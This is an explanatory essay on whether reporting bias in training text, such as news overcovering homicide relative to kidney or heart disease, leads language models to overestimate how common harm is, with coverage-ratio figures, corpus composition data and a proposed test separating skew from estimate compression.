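# Does skewed training data distort a language model's sense of how common harm is?

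## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large sample of existing text, its training corpus, which includes sources such as books, news sites, forums and encyclopedias. People write about what seems worth writing about, so murders, wars and disasters make up a much larger share of the events described in text than of the events that happen. Gordon and Van Durme called this gap between the world and its description in text "reporting bias" in their 2013 paper, *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. The open question is whether models that learn from such text behave as if harm were more common than it is.

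Kidney disease kills more Americans than homicide does, but homicide gets more news coverage. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports 55,253 US deaths from kidney disease in 2023, more than twice the 22,800 homicides that Our World in Data's *Child deaths outnumber homicides in the United States* gives for the same year. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) reports that homicide's share of coverage in the New York Times was 43 times its share of deaths. A model trained on a lot of news has therefore been trained on far more text about murder than about kidney disease, and the question is whether this leads it to estimate that murder kills more people.

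A program has no dread of murder, so "expect" needs a more exact meaning here, and that depends on how training works.

### From counts in text to predicted probabilities

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers split the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers in a way that would have made the penalty slightly smaller, and the process repeats across the corpus.

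Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus holds 100 passages which open with the same words about a death and then name either murder or kidney failure as the cause. Murder is the cause in 90 of them. If the model gives murder a probability of q, its average penalty over the 100 passages is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.9, where it comes to about 0.33. Now let the model use the real proportion instead. Of the Americans who died of one or the other in 2023, about 29% died by homicide, and with q = 0.29 the average penalty rises to about 1.15. Training therefore pushes the model away from the true proportion and toward the proportion in the text. Nothing in the procedure compares either number with the deaths themselves.

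In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also describe pretraining as fitting a probability distribution to a sample of text. They prove that well-trained models should produce some false statements even when the corpus contains none. Skew is a separate problem, because every murder report in a corpus can be accurate while the share of text about murder is still far out of proportion to how often murder happens.

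The toy example leaves out context, which matters because a model predicts the next token given everything before it. Murder is a good guess after the opening of a crime story, while a number near 55,000 is a good guess after the row label "kidney disease" in a federal mortality table. The same model learns both, so it has no single stored estimate of how common murder is, and a skew in the corpus as a whole need not show up in every context.

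Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner and certain rules. Developers typically train the model on examples of good replies, then adjust it toward replies that human raters, another model or an automatic check score highly. The aim is no longer to match the corpus, so the probability the model gives something can depend less on how often it appears in text. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier work in which such methods reduced a model's output of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so post-training can evidently suppress some of what the model learned from the corpus. But a rater can recognise a conspiracy theory and mark it down, while a slightly inflated frequency spread over thousands of unremarkable replies is much harder to spot.

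### Base rates and two kinds of estimate

A base rate is how often something happens in a stated population over a stated period. The American homicide rate in 2024 was 6.2 per 100,000 people, or roughly one person in 16,000, according to the age-adjusted figures in USAFacts' *Which states have the highest murder rates?* The rate varies by year and by place. It was 8.2 in 2021, and Mississippi's rate is 14 times New Hampshire's. A model that answers "8" to a question about 2024 may have an outdated figure rather than a general tendency to overestimate harm.

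An explicit estimate is the number a model or person gives when asked how common something is. For example, if someone asks a model how many of every 100,000 Americans died by homicide in 2024, an answer of 6 is close, and 60 is about ten times too high.

An implicit estimate is the frequency built into predictions, stories or decisions when nobody asks for a number. Homicide made up about 0.7% of American deaths in 2023, so if a model completed the sentence "An American died in 2023, and the cause of death was" a thousand times, a faithful set of completions would contain about seven homicides. If a hundred of them were homicides, the implied share would be more than thirteen times the real one, even if the same model gave the official rate correctly when asked.

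Implicit estimates are harder to interpret than they look. A murder in a detective story is not an error about the world, and even the bare sentence above may resemble crime reporting more than a death certificate. Implicit estimates are therefore a fair measure only when the task calls for real frequencies.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences instead of using stories. The models, now old, almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was less likely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". It was harder to learn from text how common a possible event is than whether an event is possible at all,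 and the question about harm is entirely about how common possible events are.

### Two senses of calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 80% sure of each of 50 answers, it should get 40 right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that models fresh from pretraining are remarkably well calibrated when they answer questions directly. The paper's explanation is that if a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce its training penalty, so pretraining should already have made this easy improvement. The paper also found that post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred replies, systematically breaks this calibration.

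Calibration about frequencies is agreement between estimated and true frequencies. If the true homicide rate is about 6 per 100,000, a model that estimates 60 does badly on that item, however confident it is. A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated even when its frequency estimates are terrible. For example, a model might estimate the frequencies of 100 different harms with 20% confidence in each estimate, get 20 right and put the other 80 far too high.

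Good calibration toward text can cause the distortion. In the invented corpus above, a probability of 0.9 for murder is exactly right as a prediction of the next words, but it is three times murder's actual share of deaths.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models have access to the distributions that describe real populations. The models performed poorly overall. A poor score doesn't show whether models overestimate, underestimate or do both, and the claim about harm requires that they overestimate. *Beyond Facts* (2026) tests a related skill, estimating frequencies from text supplied with the question. It gives models YouTube comments on films and music released after their training data ends, and asks how common various opinions are. This skill matters because an assistant that searches the web before answering may encounter more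 skewed text there, regardless of what it learned in training.

### The comparison with television

The idea that skewed information gives people a skewed picture of the world is much older than language models. Its best-known form is the cultivation claim, which George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in American communication research. Television shows far more violence than most viewers meet in their own lives, and the claim is that long exposure moves viewers' beliefs about the world toward what television shows. Heavy viewers should therefore think violence is more common than otherwise similar light viewers do. Researchers still dispute how large the effect is and what causes it, so the claim can suggest hypotheses about language models but can't be applied to them as a proven law.

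The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer raised the worry about models in Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay that The Guardian published on April 14, 2026. They point out that models learn very little from ordinary conversation. Online quarrels stay permanently in writing but the spoken reconciliations that follow go unrecorded, so chatbots "see humankind at our cruelest". Film and television scripts do little to correct this, since police dramas fill a quarter of prime-time programming. The essay's best evidence is historical. Cicero alone wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", which has made Romans in general look more devoted to their republic than the record can support.

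Schneier and Palmer argue this point without testing any model's estimate of how common something is. Most of their essay is about how chatbots may change the way people speak, and they hedge the passages on distortion with "may" and "might". They also grant that chatbots do not imitate online aggression, though they think it still shapes the replies. In the Roman case, they can describe the distortion only because somebody counted the texts and noticed it. A skewed record can therefore contain the information needed to correct it, and whether a model uses that information is a large part of the question here.

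### Where the comparison is weak

A language model should be less prone than a devoted viewer of police dramas to misjudge how common harm is, because its corpus contains statistical tables as well as stories. The viewer may never open a federal mortality report, while the model may well have processed several, along with encyclopedia articles that repeat their figures. Gordon and Van Durme note that reporting bias varies by genre, and a model that can distinguish a thriller from a government report has some chance of keeping their frequencies separate. Ordinary prose also contains clues about frequency. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily, and a report of a town's first murder in ten years shows how rare murder is there.

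A language model's lack of experience outside text, by contrast, could make the distortion worse. Kauf and colleagues observe that people learn about events by taking part in them and watching them, as well as from descriptions. Someone who watches a lot of crime shows has also walked home on thousands of evenings when nothing happened. Those evenings are evidence of how common violence is, but hardly anybody writes about them. A model trained only on text has just the tables and passing clues in that text to set against the stories. Without testing, it isn't obvious which difference has the larger effect.

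People choose how much crime news they follow, so a link between news and fear doesn't show that the news caused the fear. In a 2024 Pew survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely got it. The news may have frightened them, or people who were already frightened or lived on dangerous streets may have followed it more closely. Developers choose and filter a model's training text, so an experimenter can train two otherwise identical models on different text and attribute a difference between them to the text. This makes models much better subjects than television viewers for isolating the effect. The drawback is that no natural population of "light readers" exists for comparison, so somebody has to pay to build one.

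### Four links

The claim that skewed text distorts a model's sense of how common harm is needs four things to be true.

1. The text is skewed: harm takes up a larger share of the corpus than of events.
2. The learner copies the skew, so that pretraining leaves the model with inflated frequencies for harm.
3. The copy survives post-training.
4. What survives affects the model's answers or its conduct, meaning the numbers it gives, the stories it writes or the decisions it makes for a user.

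Nobody appears to have tested all four ideas together, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest. For example, a count of newspaper articles is evidence only about skew in the text, and only for the part of a corpus that comes from newspapers.

Skewed training text does not necessarily produce a skewed model, as research on object colours shows. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed that large text collections name a colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. It hypothesised that models inherit this reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues note that studies had repeatedly found small models amplifying it. When they asked the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, the results suggested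 that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Colour is an easy case, though, because a banana has one typical colour, whereas a homicide rate changes by year and place.

Nakkiran and colleagues showed that post-training disturbs a model's probabilities, but this could erase an inflated frequency learned in pretraining, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Tests on finished assistants cannot distinguish these possibilities. If an assistant gives accurate homicide figures, pretraining may never have copied the skew, or post-training may have corrected it. Finding out which happened requires comparing the assistant with the same model before post-training.

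An assistant's cautious advice doesn't by itself show that its training data inflated its sense of danger. Suppose an assistant can state the homicide rate accurately but still advises a visitor to a quiet town against walking home after dark. The advice could reflect an inflated implicit estimate of the risk, a developer's rule to err on the side of caution, or a reasonable judgment that avoiding even a small risk of assault is worth the price of a taxi. To show that the training text is responsible, an experimenter has to change that text while holding the rules and the stakes fixed.

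## How much news and web text overstate harm

The skew in the text is the easiest of the four links to measure, because anyone can count news articles and compare them with death certificates. Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu of Our World in Data made this comparison for the United States in 2023. They included the 12 leading causes of death, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which get heavy news coverage. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. They searched Media Cloud, an open database of online news, for articles about each cause in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News.

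Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. A coverage ratio makes these gaps comparable by dividing an event's share of mentions by its share of actual occurrences. A ratio of 1 means that coverage is proportional. The figures below are for the New York Times, and the coverage shares for homicide and terrorism are calculated from the published ratios and death counts.

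| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.1 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | about 1% | about 42% | 43 |
| Terrorism | about 0.0007% | about 12% | over 18,000 |

Accidents killed about eight times as many Americans as homicide did, yet their share of coverage was only slightly above their share of deaths. So these newspapers greatly overstate deliberate violence, but not all harm. A model that copied them faithfully would far overestimate how common murder is, but its estimate for fatal accidents would be roughly right.

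The three outlets gave similar results despite their different politics. When the team repeated the searches across more than 200 American news sources, cancer and COVID-19 got somewhat more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the shares were otherwise close.

### What the searches counted

The ratios are approximate because the searches don't exactly match the causes of death. Our World in Data's published search terms for homicide include "assault", "shooting", "execution" and "killing". These could match a report about a shooting that everybody survived or about killings in a foreign war, but the death figures count only fatal assaults in the United States. The disease searches were broad too, and count an article on insulin prices as coverage of diabetes. Even if half of the homicide articles were about something else, removing them would still leave homicide with a share of coverage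 about 27 times its share of deaths.

The published search for heart disease also seems to contain a typo, "hease" for "disease", so it may have missed some articles. Even if it had found twice as many, heart disease would have made up only about 5% of coverage, compared with 29% of deaths.

The terrorism figure of over 18,000 is much less reliable and is best read as "very large". The searches deliberately included terrorism in foreign conflicts, and Hamas attacked Israel and took hostages in 2023, but the death count covers only the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States. If nine in ten of the articles were about other countries, the ratio for the rest would be about 2,000. The original ratio would halve if terrorists had killed another 16 people in the United States and coverage had stayed the same. The team also compared coverage with global deaths, using data from 2021.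 Homicide and terrorism still received far more than their share of coverage, while malaria and tuberculosis received almost none.

The study's rule for counting articles matters more for language models than for newspaper readers. To exclude passing mentions, the team counted an article only if it used the relevant words several times. Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis*, the code behind the study, shows that this rule cut the number of New York Times articles about cancer from 2,163 to 625, and about stroke from 789 to 119. Many of the excluded articles were obituaries that mentioned the cause of death only briefly. The rule is sensible for judging what the news is about, but it may overstate the skew that a model would pick up from the same newspaper, because pretraining includes passing mentions and an obituary links a real death to its cause.

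An article can also mention a harm without implying that it is common. A report that murders had fallen to their lowest level in decades would still count as homicide coverage.

### Coverage over time

In *Death in the news*, Isch describes his 2025 study, which compared monthly American deaths from 14 risks with newspaper coverage from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, put the number of articles at 823,406. Across all the risks, changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed deaths fairly well, while coverage of cancer didn't follow them at all. If coverage had risen and fallen with deaths, a model could have learned the trends from old newspapers even if the levels were wrong.

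Isch also found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Homicide therefore received about 100 times as many articles per death as heart disease. The New York Times figures for 2023 imply a ratio of more than 400. The two estimates differ fourfold, presumably because the studies used different newspapers, years and search terms.

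The result for cancer depends even more on the method. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* cites an earlier analysis by Ritchie and Roser in which cancer received 13 to 14% of coverage, about three times its share in the newer study. Because results vary this much with the method, the figure of 43 is not a fixed value for all news coverage.

In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) looked at underlying causes of death, such as tobacco and poor diet, and found almost no correlation between their rank by deaths and their rank by media coverage. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 and received the least coverage, while motor vehicles caused less than 1% and received almost six times as much coverage as tobacco. But poor diet received the most coverage, so a slow, undramatic cause can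 sometimes get plenty of attention.

*Comparing frequency of online news coverage, worldwide mortality and perceived risk*, however, found that major online outlets gave more coverage to the diseases and injuries that killed more people worldwide. This suggests that news text contains some usable information about which diseases are common. The distortion could still be large, since coverage could track deaths quite well among diseases and still give murder forty times its share.

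Explicit death figures in the news can also overstate harm. *Online media reporting of global mortality rates and causes* added up the annual death figures that articles gave for 44 causes in 2021. The total was 155 million deaths a year, although only about 63.7 million people died in 2020. For natural disasters, the media figure was 60,000 against a best available figure of 15,071. Figures from official and academic sources added up to 144.3 million, so journalists were not the main source of the excess. One death can count toward both smoking and heart disease, which would explain at least part of it. A model that learned these numbers without their definitions could overestimate many causes of death at once, even if every number were defensible under its own definition.

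### Why people write about the unusual

Newspapers are an extreme case of reporting bias, which Gordon and Van Durme traced to two habits of ordinary communication. People leave out what their audience can already assume, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about what interests them, however rare it is. A report on a forest fire will give the number of people killed but probably not the number of chipmunks.

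The counts came from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, nearly four times as often as "breathed" and more than four times as often as "hugged". Mentions of people being late were about 15 times as common as mentions of people being on time.

They also compared mentions of crashes in general web text with American transport statistics for 2006, which allows coverage ratios to be calculated. There were 83 plane crashes, 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 4.3 million car crashes in the United States that year. Planes accounted for about 0.002% of these crashes but 23% of the mentions, a coverage ratio of roughly 12,000. The ratio was about 4.5 for motorcycles and 0.7 for cars. The comparison is rough, because the web text describes crashes from many countries and decades, some of them fictional, while the statistics cover one country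 in one year. Car crashes were still mentioned far more than the other two, so a model that copied the counts would correctly rank them as the most common, but its estimate of the gap would be far too small.

Reporting bias can also favour good news. Most races have more losers than winners, yet "won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race". A model that copied this pattern would overestimate people's chances of winning a race. Text overstates harm only where harm is the more interesting thing to write about, which is true of murder but usually not of kidney disease.

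### How much of this reaches a training corpus

Newspapers are a small part of what a model learns from. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) gives the make-up of one version of Dolma, an open corpus for training English-language models. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled sites, supply 74.6% of its tokens, and another collection of web pages supplies 6.5%. Computer code adds 13.4%, Reddit 2.9%, academic papers 2.3%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.1%. Encyclopedias can correct the impression left by crime stories only if they influence a model much more than their volume would suggest, although many ordinary web pages also repeat official statistics.

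In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a large model label a sample of web pages by topic and format. They then trained small classifiers on those labels and ran them on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. News articles made up 9.0% of the text, less than product pages (11.5%) and far less than personal blogs (22.9%). Health made up 6.5%, and crime and law 3.1%. The web therefore has about twice as much text on health as on crime and law, whereas the newspapers gave homicide several times the coverage of heart disease and cancer combined. The labels are crude, so a page on diet tips may count as health and a report of a massacre may count as politics.

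News makes up a larger share of some other corpora. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) classed 17.4% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb, another web corpus, as news articles, though a share of documents isn't directly comparable with a share of tokens. In the Polish corpus behind *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), news makes up 18.7% of all tokens and 28% of the tokens from Common Crawl. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) found news was the largest category in all seven of its South Slavic web corpora. About 60% of that news was about sport, politics, business, culture or human interest, and sport was the most common topic in most of the corpora. A lot of news has nothing to do with harm, though some political news is about war.

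How much of the newspaper skew survives this dilution depends on where a corpus gets its mentions of death. Let *w* be the share of all cause-of-death mentions that come from news, and *r* the coverage ratio for homicide in everything else. If the news resembles the New York Times, the ratio for the whole corpus is

43*w* + *r*(1 − *w*)

Suppose that *w* is 0.09, the share of news in the text that Wettig and colleagues labelled, and that *r* is 1, meaning that all other text mentions homicide in exact proportion to its share of deaths. The corpus would then overstate homicide by a factor of about 4.8. If no other text mentioned homicide at all, the factor would still be 3.9. But news may supply 9% of the tokens and a different share of the mentions of death. If medical pages discuss causes of death so often that news supplies only 2% of the mentions, and those pages rarely bring up murder,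 the whole corpus could even understate homicide. Thrillers and true-crime blogs would raise *r*.

Fiction probably adds a lot to the overstatement of harm in web text. In *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film*, Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2025) analysed more than 68,000 film deaths from Cinemorgue, a website where fans catalogue death scenes. They counted only 648 deaths from heart disease, about 1% of the total, whereas heart disease caused about a fifth of American deaths in 2021. Suicide was overrepresented. Fans may be less likely to record quiet deaths in hospital, so the site may exaggerate the skew in the films. But a web crawler would collect the site's short public descriptions rather than the films.

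### What filtering changes

Before training on web text, developers usually remove duplicates and junk, and they often apply a quality filter, a program that scores each page and keeps the best. Wettig and colleagues measured how two such filters changed the mix of pages. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, while DCLM-fasttext scores them by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

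| Share of tokens | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

FineWeb-Edu more than doubled the share of health pages and reduced the share on crime and law, so it probably weakened the skew toward violence. DCLM-fasttext removed more than half of the news but nearly tripled the share of creative writing, so its overall effect on the skew is hard to guess. Neither filter was designed to correct how often murder appears in the text.

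Other developers change the mixture too. In *FLUX* (2026), health is the largest topic in the filtered corpus, at 9.53%. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorted its web text into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then filtered it and adjusted the proportions. Unless developers publish their final mixture, outsiders can only guess how much of the newspaper skew remains.

Filters for toxic or violent language may not correct the overstatement of harm, because their effect on frequencies depends on what they remove. A filter that looks for insults and threats would probably keep a soberly written murder report. One that looks for violent words might remove both the report and a government page explaining that murder is rare.

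Filtering can also leave a skew largely intact. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four open pretraining corpora that had been curated in different ways. They found very similar political positions in all four across eight policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a tendency runs through most of the web, selecting different pages may do little to change it. However, the study measured political positions rather than the frequency of harm, and the filters in the table did change how much text was about health.

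### Positive words and missing counts

Dodds and colleagues reported in 2015 that everyday language leans toward positive words. Their finding concerns the feeling that words carry rather than the frequency of events, so text could still make the world look dangerous. A corpus could be full of birthday wishes and praise for new phones and still mention murder far more often than kidney disease. The finding does count against the broader claim that models learn from a generally gloomy record of human life. Product pages and personal blogs make up more than a third of the web text that Wettig and colleagues labelled, and they probably contain little violence.

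To estimate *w* and *r* better, someone would have to count harmful events in an open training corpus and compare the counts with official rates. Of the works described here, only Gordon and Van Durme's compares mentions of harm in web text with official figures, and it covers only crashes. The newer audits count topics, formats and political positions. Researchers have counted mentions of diseases in a training corpus, but murders are harder to count because so much writing about them is fiction. A useful count would have to distinguish real murders from invented ones and record where and when each real one happened, so that American deaths could be compared with American statistics.

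## What a learner should conclude from skewed text

Skewed text need not mislead a reader who knows how skewed it is. If *p* is an event's true share and *r* is its coverage ratio, its share of the text is

*t* = *r* × *p*

which only rearranges the definition of the coverage ratio. In round numbers, homicide causes 1% of deaths and, with the New York Times ratio of 43, takes up 43% of the coverage. A learner that copies the text estimates 43%. One that knows the ratio divides by it and gets 1%, and so does one that ignores the stories and trusts the official table.

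Gordon and Van Durme describe how software simply copied the skew in its data at Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common sense. The software once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person from that period in the database was.

Dividing by the ratio works only if the learner has the ratio roughly right. Using 20 instead of 43 gives a homicide estimate of about 2%. A language model has no published ratio for its corpus, so it would have to work one out from clues. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking at sentences in which something unexpected happens. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do break. They also suggest looking at how writers identify people and things in passing, although even there they found far more mentions of planes that crashed than of planes that landed. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in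 *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tried to use sentences like the one about the glass with GPT-2 and other models of that period. This usually made the models worse at picking the likely outcome of an event, apparently because they gave too little weight to the word "not". Current models handle negation much better, so such sentences may be more useful to them.

A learner could also correct only part of the skew. One simple way to describe this is to average the true share and the text share in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A true share of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6, and a text share of 43% has log-odds of about −0.28. The midpoint is −2.44, or a share of about 8%. If the text share gets a tenth of the weight instead of half, the result is about 1.5%.

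The result depends heavily on the scale used for averaging. A plain average of 1% and 43% is 22%, and putting only a tenth of the weight on coverage, the 43% figure, still gives about 5%. Log-odds suit the problem because a coverage ratio multiplies frequencies, and multiplying a small frequency is nearly the same as adding to its log-odds. That makes the rule convenient, but it doesn't show that any language model follows it.

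An estimate that homicide causes 8% of deaths would still be well below the true shares for heart disease and cancer. A model could therefore correctly rank both above homicide while overestimating homicide eightfold.

### Overestimates without skewed text

A learner can also overestimate homicide when its information isn't skewed. Suppose someone sees three trees of an unfamiliar species and all three are enormous. The species is probably tall, but three trees are a small sample and most trees aren't enormous, so a sensible guess at the species' average height lies between the height of these three and that of trees in general. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, use this example to explain how people estimate proportions. People who are unsure how big a group is move their estimate toward the size of a typical group. This shift, called compression,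 makes them overestimate small groups and underestimate big ones.

In their model, with L standing for log-odds,

L(estimate) = *γ* L(*p*) + (1 − *γ*) L(*m*)

where *m* is the share that the person would expect before learning anything about the particular group, and *γ* is the weight on what the person has learned. Take a true share of 1%, an expected share of 10% and a *γ* of 0.7, so that the estimate moves three-tenths of the way toward 10%. The result is about 2%. This learner's information about homicide was accurate, and it still doubled the figure because it was unsure.

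Landy and colleagues reanalysed two large surveys in which people estimated the make-up of their own countries. In one, an Ipsos MORI poll of 14 countries, 95 of the 98 average estimates erred in the direction that compression predicts. The estimates typically differed from the truth by 17 percentage points and from the model's predictions by 6. Respondents in every country overestimated the number of immigrants, sometimes by a factor of eight, an error that looked like the result of alarmist news. Yet in most countries the estimate was lower than compression alone would produce for a group of that size.

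The same arithmetic comes close to the results of two YouGov polls, in which Americans estimated that 30% of adults were gay or lesbian (the true figure was 3%), 29% were bisexual (4%) and 21% were transgender (0.6%). Moving each true figure three-quarters of the way to 50% in log-odds gives 30%, 31% and 22%. Three figures fitted after the fact are weak evidence, but the rule doesn't depend on what the groups are. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found the same errors when people estimated how many Americans have a valid passport or own a washing machine, which news coverage is unlikely to explain.

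A language model might compress its estimates because it is uncertain, as people do, or because its corpus contains many people's compressed guesses. Either would be easy to mistake for the effect of the news, because compression raises estimates of homicide, which is rare, and lowers estimates of heart disease, which is common, and newspaper coverage is skewed in the same directions. Heart disease causes 29% of deaths, and moving that three-tenths of the way toward 10% gives about 22%. A model that put homicide at 2% and heart disease at 22% would look as if news coverage had skewed its estimates, but compression could have produced both numbers from a balanced corpus. An overestimate of a rare harm is therefore not enough to show that the text distorted the model's estimates.

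### Comparing harms of equal frequency

Comparing two harms with the same true frequency can separate the explanations. Suppose homicide and an undramatic disease each cause 1% of deaths, but the disease gets only 0.1% of the coverage. Compression would raise the estimated frequency of both equally, while skewed text would raise the estimate for homicide and leave the estimate for the disease unchanged or lower it.

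Both effects fit in one formula. Let *s* be the skew, meaning the log-odds of an event's share of text minus the log-odds of its true share, and let *λ* be the weight that the learner gives to coverage. Then

L(estimate) = *γ* [L(*p*) + *λs*] + (1 − *γ*) L(*m*)

Subtracting the disease's estimate from homicide's cancels the terms they share and leaves *γλ*(*s*₁ − *s*₂). If coverage has no weight, the difference is zero however strong the compression is. The table below gives the estimates for the two harms, first without compression and then with the same compression as before.

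| Weight on coverage | Homicide | Disease | Homicide, compressed | Disease, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One tenth | 1.5% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| One half | 8% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| All | 43% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.4% |

With a tenth of the weight on coverage and some compression, both estimates are too high, at 2.7% and 1.7%. A researcher who looked at only one of them could not tell skew from compression, but the gap between them reveals the skew. The comparison needs signed errors, which distinguish overestimates from underestimates. In the half-weight row, the compressed estimate for the disease is slightly too low, while the one for homicide is much too high. An unsigned score would record these as a small and a large error of the same kind.

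Exact matches are hard to find among real causes of death, but a reversed ranking is also informative. Compressing two estimates equally brings them closer together without swapping their order. Kidney disease causes about 1.8% of American deaths and homicide about 0.7%, and the compression used above turns these into about 3% and 1.6%. If a model ranked homicide above kidney disease, equal compression couldn't explain the error.

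The test's weak point is its assumption that both estimates are pulled toward 10% with equal strength. If the learner is less sure about the disease than about homicide, its estimate for the disease moves further toward 10%. With a *γ* of 0.5 for the disease and 0.7 for homicide, a learner with no skew would estimate 3.2% and 2.0%, which could hide a moderate skew toward homicide. Greater uncertainty about homicide would have the opposite effect, making an unskewed learner look skewed. Landy and colleagues raise the same problem about people. Those who feel threatened by minorities give higher estimates of their numbers, which could come from prejudice or from knowing less about them. A researcher can ask a model about each harm many times in different words and check whether the answers vary more for one than for the other, although a model may also repeat a wrong number consistently.

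Choosing dramatic harms by their measured coverage ratios is better than choosing them by how frightening they seem. Fatal accidents are dramatic, but newspapers barely overstate how common they are. If a model overestimated accidents as badly as murders, relative to diseases of similar frequency, newspaper coverage would be a poor explanation for the error.

Psychologists already disagree about a comparison of this type. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) describe experiments in which people looked at sets of faces and estimated how many were Black or White. When the minority made up 25% of a set, participants overestimated it more if it was Black than if it was White. When Black faces made up 45%, the average estimate was above 50%, which compression toward a figure below 50% can't produce. Kardosh and Sklar argue that people overestimate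 minorities because minority faces attract attention and are easier to remember, though they accept that compression also plays a part.

Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that the claim about social groups rested on a single experiment, and that people also overestimate the rarer colour in a collection of marbles. Kardosh and Sklar point to a later replication that they had preregistered. Even if the result holds, a difference in estimates at equal frequency shows only that something about the topic matters. In a language model, the cause could be the amount of coverage, exaggerated guesses that people wrote and the model repeated, or post-training that made the model cautious about violence.

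### Why the stated number and the behaviour can differ

A model need not give coverage the same weight in every task. A direct question about the homicide rate calls for an official figure, so the model may give coverage almost no weight. But it may also be asked to continue a story about a woman who hasn't answered her phone since the previous evening. Stories that open like this tend to end badly, so a good model of text should predict trouble, even if it can also state accurately how rarely a missed call means that someone has come to harm. If the woman's brother describes the same situation and asks for advice, the same prediction would overstate the chance that she has come to harm.

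Gordon and Van Durme accept that text frequencies are sometimes more useful than real-world ones. A program that parses sentences needs to know how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in writing, regardless of how often real cats meow. Pretraining rewards a language model for learning both kinds of frequency, so the model may use the text's frequency where someone needs the real one.

There is evidence that models fail to use facts they have. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because text so often links short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The researchers tested models on 500 everyday choices with similarly misleading associations. Gemini got 3.6% of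 them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. In a separate test about scientists, models often chose the wrong person even though they answered correctly when asked about the decisive facts alone.

The paper also offers a proof that the answer with the more frequent association in pretraining can win even when the prompt supports the other one. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt doesn't help the model choose between the two associations. The paper acknowledges that a model may avoid the error if the two often appeared together in its training data and it learned when each one applies. Homicide and official death counts often appear together in text, so a direct question about homicide rates should be one of the easier cases, but the brother's question about his sister gives the model no such cue.

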